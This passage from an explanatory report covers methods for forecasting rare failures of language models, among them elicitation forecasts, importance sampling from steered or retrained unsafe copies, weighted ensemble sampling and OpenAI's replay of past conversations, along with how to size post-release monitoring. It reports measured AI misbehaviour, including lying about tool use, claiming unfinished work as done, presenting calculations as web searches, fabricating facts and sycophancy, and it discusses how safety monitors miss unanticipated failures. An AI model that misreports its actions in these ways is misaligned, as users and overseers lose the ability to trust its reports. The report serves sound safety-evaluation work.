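| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
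| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad output across all queries, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line clearly did better, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, highlights a better result, that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when the team used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. For forecasts of the riskiest query, Jones and colleagues report that 72% were within a factor of ten. If these are the same forecasts that had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of those errors may be harmless, since some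 of the probabilities were as low as 1 in 10⁴⁰.

According to the summary, forecasts of misaligned answers also had an average error of 0.05 in the probability itself, against 0.12 for the alternative. These averages include questions where some system prompt in the test set had already made the misaligned answer the more likely one, so a forecast was hardly needed. On the remaining questions, the forecasts had a much smaller advantage, with an average error of 0.14 against 0.18.

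In a smaller experiment that came closer to what an operator needs, the team sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the keyword. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability had an average error of 0.17 and were right in 75% of cases about whether it would exceed 0.5.

The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked that. The invented service in this report writes 10 million replies a day, so a one-day forecast based on a test of 10,000 queries would stay within the range they tested.

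### Why forecasts run high and when they run low

In those tests, the forecast for the riskiest query was usually too high; it was too low only 34% of the time. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) attributes this to the method's treating the highest score among 1,000 test queries as a 1-in-1,001 event. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the riskiest of 1,000 random queries is about a 1-in-1,800 event, while the tenth riskiest is a 1-in-105 event, close to the 1 in 100 that the method assumes. The method therefore plots the top score as a more common event than it is, which makes the line too steep.

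*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, which analyses the same estimator, describes this as a built-in bias towards over-prediction, and as the safer direction of error. An operator who trusts too high a forecast runs some unnecessary checks. Schwarzer and Niekum show that plotting the points slightly differently would remove the bias, but not the random error.

The forecast can also be too low if the true scores curve upwards instead of following a straight line, or if users send a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. Suppose 1 query in 100,000 uses an unusual phrasing that makes the model fail half the time. A test set of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including one. The forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 1 in 60, as in the table, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of those queries uses this phrasing. In the driving example, an operator who forgot about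 debris underestimated the crash rate for the same reason.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found that forecasts can be too low on real queries. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they fitted a line to 250 prompts and used it to predict the probability for the riskiest of 2,050 others, only about eight times as many. The prediction was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this example because its error was large, though it wasn't the largest.

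The results probably differ from Anthropic's partly because the Claude queries were much more alike. A single model wrote all the queries about a given substance from the same instruction, whereas real users ask about many things in many ways. Forecasts from artificial queries are therefore likely to look more reliable than they will be on real traffic.

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large stand-in for deployment, then adjust the model so that its results on the test set predict its worst results on the stand-in. To discourage the model from becoming predictable by failing more often, they leave out any adjustment that would raise the risk of the query it is based on. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor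 of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of about three. The training set presumably has to contain the rare kinds of query, so the method doesn't solve the problem of kinds the developer has never seen.

### One query asked 10,000 times

The forecasts take each query's elicitation probability as given, but measuring one by plain sampling takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much harmful behavior can go unnoticed when only one reply is checked. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test, to five openly available models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they first generated one reply by always choosing the model's most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 random replies. A grader decided which replies were harmful.

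| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Grader errors could account for some of the increase. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 safe reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to produce at least one harmful reply even if the model were perfectly safe. The low figure for Olmo-3 suggests a lower error rate. If false alarms were spread evenly, the grader could have wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of that model's safe replies. It may make more mistakes on other models' replies, and Angell and colleagues list grader errors among their method's limits.

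### Sampling from an unsafe copy

To avoid sampling 10,000 replies to every query, Angell and colleagues sample from a copy of the model that fails more often and then reweight the results. This is importance sampling, as in the driving studies, but applied to the model's words instead of traffic. Each reply's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Both probabilities can be computed exactly, which is an advantage over the driving studies, where the simulator has to estimate how common each traffic situation is.

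They make the copy with activation steering, which needs no training. They average the model's internal activations separately over harmful and harmless examples, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful replies more likely. To keep the copy close to the original, they can blend the two models' token probabilities, or let the copy write the first few tokens and the original finish. They choose the settings with the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests, then use the same copy for all the requests.

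Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the altered copy 4 times in 10. If the copy made every harmful reply more likely by the same factor, each harmful reply from it would get a weight of 1/4,000. About 200 of 500 replies from the copy would be harmful, so the estimate would be (200 × 1/4,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 5.5% of that value. Sampling the original directly would take 3.3 million replies to reach the same precision, nearly 7,000 times as many.

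The actual saving was much smaller, a factor of 10 to 20, because real copies make some harmful replies far more likely than others. The weights therefore vary widely, and a few large ones dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues found similar savings for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, using 20 leading questions for each.

The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per query, which is a weak test for the rarest failures. They acknowledge that a rate based on one or two harmful replies is very imprecise. The tests also covered only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

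Because these estimates take less compute, the researchers could test how much the wording of a request matters. Grok-3, a model from xAI, rewrote each of 309 requests in 25 ways that were not meant to trick the models. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4 gave a harmful reply to the original wording about 1 time in a million and to the riskiest rewrite 19% of the time. A safety record for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the same request in other words.

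Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the risk of the worst query, as Jones and colleagues had done. The forecast no longer depends on one fixed sentence, because the estimates cover any reply that the grader marks as harmful. The forecasts matched the results well, but the test was easy. Angell and colleagues split the rewrites at random, 30% for the test set and 70% for deployment, so the deployment set was only a little more than twice as large. Nearly every request had rewrites in both sets, so the deployment set contained almost no new kinds of request.

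### Extrapolating between two models

A developer can also mix an unsafe copy with the original model by taking a weighted average of the numerical scores the two give each possible next token. Changing the weights produces a range of mixtures from the copy to the original. As the original's weight increases, harmful replies become rarer, and the logarithm of their rate falls roughly linearly.

If a mixture with 60% of the original's scores complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, one with 70% complies 1% of the time, and one with 80% complies 0.1% of the time, the line predicts that the original will comply once in 100,000 tries. The developer needs only a few thousand replies because all the measurements are made where failures are fairly common.

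In 2026, researchers tried this on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy that no longer refused harmful requests. They took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling. The task was to sort requests into risky and safe ones, which is easier than measuring how often the model complies with each.

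One objection is that the copy may use different words from the original when it fails. Suppose the original calls users idiots once in a million replies and clowns once in 100,000, while the copy calls them idiots all the time but never clowns. As the copy's share grows, "idiot" becomes more common and "clown" doesn't. The extrapolated rate of insults would then be about 1 in a million, but the true rate is 11 in a million. A possible remedy is to limit how much more likely any single token can become than it is in the original, which keeps one insult from replacing the others.

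Importance sampling has a milder version of this problem. As long as the copy can output "clown", the estimate is correct on average but usually too low, as the crash rate was when debris rarely appeared in the simulated runs. Extrapolation isn't correct on average in this case, because it assumes a straight-line relationship that researchers have observed but not proved.

### Training a copy to fail

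Steering needs examples of the failure, which may not exist if the failure is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead retrain a copy of the model to fail. They reward it for steps towards the failure and penalise it for departing too far from the original. For example, if the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the reward could favour the delete command. They increase the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

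To check the method on extremely rare events, they needed some with known probabilities. They mostly used the appearance of a chosen token in a short passage. The model gives the probability of that token at every step, so they could calculate how likely it was to appear from ordinary passages, even if it never appeared in them. They tested 319 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion).

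For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token passages from GPT-2, sampling about 1,100 passages from the retrained copy put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling would have needed 92 million passages. The saving was still more than 800-fold after counting the retraining.

The saving was much smaller when the event was three chosen tokens appearing in a given order. The table shows the results for ten-token passages, again with 95% of estimates within a factor of ten.

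| Probability of the event | Plain samples needed | Samples from the copy | Saving after training | Saving including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 12× | 0.02× |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 113× | 0.4× |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 388× | 1.4× |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020× | 7.6× |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |

In these tests, training a copy gave a net saving, after counting the training itself, only for events rarer than about 1 in 30,000. When the three tokens could appear in any order, the largest net saving was only 11-fold, because the copy had to learn several routes to the event. A harmful reply can take far more forms than three tokens in any order, so the savings on real failures could be smaller.

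The copy may also miss some routes altogether. Yang and colleagues warn that when the sample contains no example of a neglected route, the weights can look reassuringly even. They could detect this in their tests because they knew the true probabilities, but a developer studying a real failure would not know them.

Retraining also takes a lot of sampling. In the single-token tests, each copy used 38,400 passages. At that rate, training a separate copy for each of 10,000 risky queries would take 384 million replies before any measurement began. Angell and colleagues' single steered copy is much more practical for a long list of queries, and retraining makes more sense for a few failures that would be catastrophic.

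### Splitting unfinished replies

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of altered copies. Their method is similar to the multilevel splitting used for crashes. The model starts many replies at once and pauses every few tokens. At each pause, the method duplicates unfinished replies that seem to be heading towards a failure and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weights so that each group of similar replies keeps its total weight.

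Suppose the model has begun 1,000 replies, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and 10 of them look dangerous. The method makes 500 copies from those 10 and keeps 500 of the other 990. The dangerous group still has a total weight of 1%, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. If 50 of the 500 copies end in failure and no other replies do, the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.00002, or 1 in 1,000. At that rate, plain sampling with 1,000 replies would find one failure on average.

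The estimate is correct on average no matter how the method groups the replies, but poor grouping makes it noisier. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, using a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. When they grouped replies by how toxic the text was so far, the method did worse than plain sampling, because the first few words of a toxic story often look harmless. It did better when they grouped early text by the model's internal activations and switched to the toxicity score later, but the best version in that test still needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

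Liu and colleagues ran Angell and colleagues' method on the same prompt. Its estimates varied so much between runs that, by the formula Liu and colleagues use for their own method, it needed about 1.6 times as many samples as plain sampling. The test used one prompt and a tiny model, and the developers of a competing method ran it, so it doesn't refute the 10- to 20-fold saving. But it suggests that a developer should compare any shortcut with plain sampling on a failure common enough to measure both ways.

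Weighted ensembles also help when an operator later changes the definition of a failure. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. A version of their method that grouped by activations reused the old samples and gave an estimate within about 1% of the reference value. The estimate from the steered copy was 58% too low because the copy had concentrated on the original, more toxic kind of story.

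### From risky queries to a sampling plan

Suppose the service with 10 million replies a day receives each of 10,000 risky queries 100 times a day, and each query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Together, these queries produce a million replies and 100 failures a day. Assume for now that no other replies fail. The table compares four ways to check the traffic.

| Plan | Checks a day | Failures among the checked replies |
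|---|---|---|
| 1% of all replies | 100,000 | 1 |
| 10% of replies to risky queries | 100,000 | 10 |
| All replies to risky queries | 1 million | 100 |
| All replies | 10 million | 100 |

An operator who knows which queries are risky can cover every failure by checking only the replies to those queries, which takes a tenth of the work of checking every reply. Each day, a monitor with 80% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would catch 80 failures and give the operator about 1,000 false alarms to read.

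Forecasting only the riskiest query would not have led to this plan. A query that fails half the time but arrives once a day causes one failure every two days, while the 10,000 milder ones cause 100 every day. To decide where to check, an operator should multiply each query's elicitation probability by how often it arrives. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the chance of at least one bad output can be high even when no single query is very risky.

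The operator first has to find the risky queries. Sending each of the 10,000 once would produce one failure on average and reveal almost nothing about the rest. At Angell and colleagues' figure of about 500 samples per query for a probability near 1 in 10,000, measuring them all would take 5 million replies from an altered copy. Screening ten times as many candidates would take 50 million replies, or five days' worth of traffic. The operator could use less computation by first calculating the probability of a few typical bad sentences, as Jones and colleagues did, and then sampling only the queries that look risky. This could miss queries whose bad replies use unexpected words.

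Checking all replies to the risky queries works even if the estimated failure rate is wrong. If the true elicitation probability is ten times the estimate, the operator still catches every failure on those queries, but finds 1,000 a day instead of 100. An operator who checks only enough of these replies for a 95% chance of catching at least one failure needs about 37,000 checks if the estimate is right, but 370,000 if the true probability is a tenth of it.

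The plan does depend on a complete list. Because rewording can turn a safe query into a risky one, the list has to cover kinds of request instead of exact wordings, and a classifier has to recognise them in live traffic. If the classifier misses a fifth of the risky replies, 20 failures a day will be in the rest of the traffic. A 1% random sample of that traffic, checked by the same monitor, would catch one about every six days. That is slow, but without the sample the operator would never learn that the classifier was missing anything.

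None of these studies measured how often real users send risky queries, which a developer can learn only from actual conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release. An operator could calculate elicitation probabilities for live queries, track the highest ones and refit the line as traffic changes. This would give some warning before the first failure, and the forecast would include new kinds of query as soon as users sent them.

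## OpenAI's replay of past conversations through unreleased models

To turn the risk of individual queries into a failure rate, an operator has to know how often users send each one. OpenAI has that information in its logs, which deployment simulation uses as its starting point. An unreleased model answers messages that people sent to its predecessor, so common requests appear more often in the simulation than rare ones. If the replay is faithful, failures also occur at their natural rate, and the results don't need reweighting.

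### From a sampled conversation to a check after release

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep everything up to each chosen message and delete what came after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
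4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. But simulating one reply can't show a failure that builds up over several of the new model's replies.

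The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. About 200,000 each came from the reasoning models GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, also a reasoning model. The team left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from business customers, programmers and OpenAI's own staff. The measured rates therefore describe ordinary text chats, and a company that builds its own product on the same model may see quite different rates.

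The team tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven cover disallowed or sensitive content, such as hate, extremism and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished work the model hasn't done.

GPT-5 did all the grading, before and after release, so the comparison only tests how well the method forecasts GPT-5's flags. The true failure rate could be different. If the grader misses nine failures in ten, it misses them in both counts, and the forecast still looks accurate. False alarms also inflate both counts. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 good reply in 20,000 would add 5 flags per 100,000 replies to each count, enough to account for all the extremism that the team measured in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

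### Which failures become more common

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know which failures will increase. Williams and colleagues predicted this by comparing the simulated rates of the old and new models. As a benchmark, they used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. The comparison covers nine categories of disallowed content across three changes of model, for a total of 27 cases.

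| Change in the real rate | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| By less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

For large changes, the simulation was clearly better than the challenging prompts. In five of the 13 cases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly and the challenging prompts did not, and the reverse never happened. Three of those five cases concern extremism. No model failed any of the challenging prompts on that subject, so they gave no predicted direction, which the team counted as a wrong answer. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7.

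For small changes in rate, neither method did much better than chance. This does little harm, since such changes hardly affect how much an operator should check.

In the forum post announcing their work, Williams and colleagues attribute the 12 of 13 (92%) result to their GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases come from that release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives 92% as the figure for all 20 categories, but the correct figure is 84%.

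Challenging prompts are even less suited to forecasting the rate itself. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the challenging prompts about harassment, while the grader flagged harassment in only 0.063% of its real replies. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 0.035% to 0.020%.

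### How close the forecast rates came

The table shows GPT-5.4's rates for six of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000. Calculator hacking, in the last row, means presenting a calculation as a web search, as GPT-5.1 often did.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
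| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. Across all the releases, half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, according to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

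Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs (20 categories in each of three releases). This is weaker evidence for the simulation's accuracy than it seems, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others, and any forecast that gets the ranking roughly right will correlate well. In GPT-5.4's traffic, fabricated facts were almost 150 times as common as the rarest category. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

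In the team's main registered test, the simulation did not beat the baseline of reusing the previous model's rates. The team scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average.

That average depends almost entirely on three categories, because the scoring rule gives much more weight to common failures. The simulation scored much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking and much better on lying about tools, while the differences in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5 and the one for fabricated facts by a factor of only 2.5, but the rule penalized the second error about 40 times as much. An operator who cares most about rare, severe failures would want a different score.

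The simulation is most useful when a category's rate changes substantially. In eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. It was closer in only three of the nine categories that changed less. Nobody knows in advance which categories will change more, so a cautious planner would compare the forecast with the old rate and check more at first if they differ widely.

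A second registered test compared the simulation's forecasts with rates estimated from challenging prompts. The simulation was better in six of nine categories, and its average advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The challenging-prompt baseline was fairly weak. For each category, the team drew a line through the results of three earlier models and extended it to estimate a rate for GPT-5.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, this gave 0.7 per 100,000, when the real rate was 11.4.

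### Corrections after the results were known

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. On 20 April, after the release but before looking at the real rates, they replaced these with new forecasts from a more realistic version of the simulator. After seeing the results, they found two errors in the baselines. One had weakened the estimates from challenging prompts. The other was a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

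| Version | Better than the previous rate | Better than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April, after release, real rates unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected, real rates known | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so there is no sign that the team adjusted the analysis in its own favour. But the team says the final result against challenging prompts doesn't count as confirmation, because they corrected it after seeing the outcome. Only the March forecasts were made entirely before release, and neither advantage was statistically significant in those forecasts.

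### The failure that was 21 times as common as forecast

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted that it would nearly disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. An operator who had assumed GPT-5.2's rate would have been wrong by a factor of 3.

Chance can't explain an error this large. If the simulation contained about 200,000 replies, roughly the number of conversations the team had from GPT-5.2, the forecast was based on about three cases. The real rate would have produced about 70.

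GPT-5.4's next-largest errors were much smaller, but the five forecasts that missed by the largest factors were all too low. Overall, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low and seven were too high.

### Separating the environment from the conversations

To separate errors in the replay environment from the effect of out-of-date conversations, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. This gave them three rates for each category:

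- A, the real rate of GPT-5.4
- B, the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations
- C, the rate when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast

The forecast error is C/A, which splits into two factors:

C/A = (B/A) × (C/B)

B and A come from the same model and the same kind of conversations, so B/A measures the error due to the replay environment. C and B come from the same model and the same environment, so C/B measures the effect of using older conversations.

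The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose GPT-5.4's real failure rate is 40 per 100,000, but the rate is 20 when it replays its own conversations and 30 when it replays GPT-5.2's. The replay environment halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by half, so the forecast is only 25% too low. A developer who compared only the 30 with the 40 would think the simulator was more accurate than it is.

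In the study, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment accounted for a factor of at least 8 (21 / 2.5 = 8.4). The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because a replayed model needs realistic results from web searches and files that may have changed.

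This is encouraging in one way, because a developer can improve its own software but can't stop users' habits from changing. The conversations used for the GPT-5.4 forecast were about 6 to 15 weeks old, and changes in users' behaviour over that time had a limited effect on the forecast's accuracy. GPT-5.4 was a fairly ordinary update, though. Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide little evidence about a model with major new abilities, which people might use for things they had never tried.

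### The rarest new failure the audit could rule out

For unlisted failures, the team's threshold allows for ten new kinds and requires ten occurrences of each. It follows from a short calculation.

Let θ be the true rate of one new kind and N the number of replies in the sample. If the replies are independent and θ is small, the number of occurrences follows a Poisson distribution with mean Nθ. To keep the total chance of missing any of ten kinds at 5%, the chance of missing each one can be at most 0.5%. The threshold is therefore the rate at which

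probability of 9 or fewer occurrences = 0.005

A Poisson distribution satisfies this when its mean is 20.0. If Nθ = 20 and N = 700,000, then θ is 2.86 per 100,000. The table shows how much each requirement adds.

| Occurrences required | New kinds allowed for | Mean number of occurrences needed | Threshold per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 2.24 |
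| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.86 |

The first row is the rule of three, and the last is the team's threshold. Most of the difference between them comes from requiring ten occurrences, and allowing for ten new kinds adds relatively little.

The 700,000 replies were real and collected after release. Before release, the sample is usually smaller. With 200,000 simulated replies, the same calculation gives a threshold of 10 per 100,000. An audit of that size might miss a kind of failure that happens 1,000 times a day on a service with 10 million daily replies. OpenAI gives a much lower floor for its experiments, 1 in 200,000 messages, but at that rate the audit would turn up only about one case, too few to reliably reveal a pattern.

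The calculation also assumes perfect recall, meaning the audit never overlooks a kind of failure that appears ten times or more. If the audit recognised only half of the individual cases and still needed to recognise ten, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000.

There is little evidence on the audit's recall. The audit would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but the team ran this test when they already knew about the behavior, which was fairly common. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic, which is weak evidence about its recall.

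OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a more direct test of a related monitor, which rates the severity of misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. OpenAI removed one known category at a time from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a failure nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3 or above, the level human reviewers mainly look at. The ChatGPT audit may work better or worse than this monitor, but assuming perfect recall looks optimistic.

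### From a forecast to a sample size

Williams and colleagues forecast failure rates but don't say how much of a model's traffic to check after release, so an operator has to work that out from the forecast.

The simulation forecast 25.1 hate failures per 100,000 replies, which would be 2,510 a day in the service with 10 million replies a day. If a monitor catches 80% of the failures it sees, each check has a 0.8 × 0.000251 chance, or about 1 in 5,000, of catching one. The table converts this chance into sample sizes for three goals, assuming that people confirm every flag.

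| Goal | Catches expected at the forecast rate | Checks | Share of one day's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of catching at least one failure | 3 | 14,900 | 0.15% |
| 90% chance of noticing that the true rate is double the forecast | 13 | 65,000 | 0.65% |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 96 | 478,000 | 4.8% |

The number of checks is about 5,000 times the number of catches. For the middle row, the operator would raise an alarm at 20 catches. If the forecast is right, there would be that many less than 5% of the time.

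The real rate was 39.0 per 100,000. An operator who made 14,900 checks a day would have caught 33 failures in the first week instead of the expected 21, enough to suggest that the forecast was too low. The plan would still have worked, with a 99% chance of catching at least one failure each day.

Before using a published forecast this way, an operator should find out how many of the grader's flags are real failures. If half are false alarms, the true failure rate is half the forecast and every check count in the table doubles. Filters that block some bad replies before users see them have a similar effect. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.5 card that its forecasts cover the model alone and that it expects lower rates in the live service.

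### A sampling rate fixed at launch

The forecast describes an average over a short period. For GPT-5.4, the team compared it with real traffic from the second and third weeks after release. But a model may stay in service for months, and the weekly rates in the typical category drifted a good deal over that time.

Part of this variation may be chance. If the weekly rates come from the same samples as the rest of the study, a typical week contains between 14,000 and 50,000 conversations, depending on the model. A failure with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear between one and five times a week, so its measured rate could easily double from one week to the next even if the true rate stayed the same.

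Even so, an operator shouldn't set a sampling rate at launch and leave it alone. If the rate of hateful replies halves some weeks after release, the chance of catching at least one failure in a day's 14,900 checks falls from 95% to 78%, and a day without a catch no longer means much. If the rate doubles, the same checks will catch about 42 failures a week instead of 21. The operator will notice the rise only by comparing each week's catches with the forecast.

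In the categories that varied most, failure rates changed more from one model to the next than they did while any one model was in use. It therefore makes sense to check heavily just after a release, then adjust the sampling rate every week or so based on the failures found. A developer can also rerun the simulation whenever it changes the model's instructions.

Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from a long period, hoping to cover more kinds of use. After seeing how much the rates drifted, they suggest that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

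### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't read ChatGPT's logs, so the team repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Volunteers contributed the conversations in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

Forecasts based on WildChat differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given category. These predictions were right 64% of the time, which is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing between models.

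*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives more detail and adds two older models. In its analysis, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1 also reproduced calculator hacking at about its real rate, although nobody had seen that behaviour in 2023. This suggests that old conversations can reveal new failures when those failures come from the model rather than from what users ask.

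The six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools and claiming to work in the background, had forecast errors about 37 times as large as the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that difference, since 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11. The short conversations also help explain it. About two thirds contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

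Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they judge dishonesty. In the paper, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error in the dishonesty categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest effect for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's doubts. The error there roughly tripled.

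If its privacy terms allow, a company that runs a chatbot on someone else's model can replay its own customers' conversations through a new version before switching to it, instead of relying on WildChat. The sample will be smaller than OpenAI's, but it will match the traffic that the company has to monitor.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has published this kind of forecast for several models. In the April 2026 GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI estimates that about 56 of every 100,000 replies from the model would violate the harassment policy. It also calls the method experimental and says the estimates sometimes contain significant biases.

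Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gave a harassment forecast of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. Most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 must come from changes in how OpenAI simulates and grades replies, because the same card compares simulations of both models and finds significant changes in only two categories of disallowed content, neither of them harassment. The service with 10 million replies a day would need 6,700 checks a day at the older rate and 43,500 at the newer one. An operator who takes a rate from a system card needs to use the same definition of failure as the grader that produced it.

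OpenAI says it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with real traffic after release because these changes had altered the simulation too much. It says it will prioritize such checks in future. Until it does, the strongest evidence for the method remains the study of GPT-5.4 and its predecessors. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the old simulator and graders until the check is complete.

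The GPT-5.6 card reports that when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations in the new version of the simulator, the simulated rates differed from its real rates by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour. This tests the environment but not the effect of changing conversations. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking. That is encouraging, but an earlier version of the simulator had underestimated this failure by a factor of 21.

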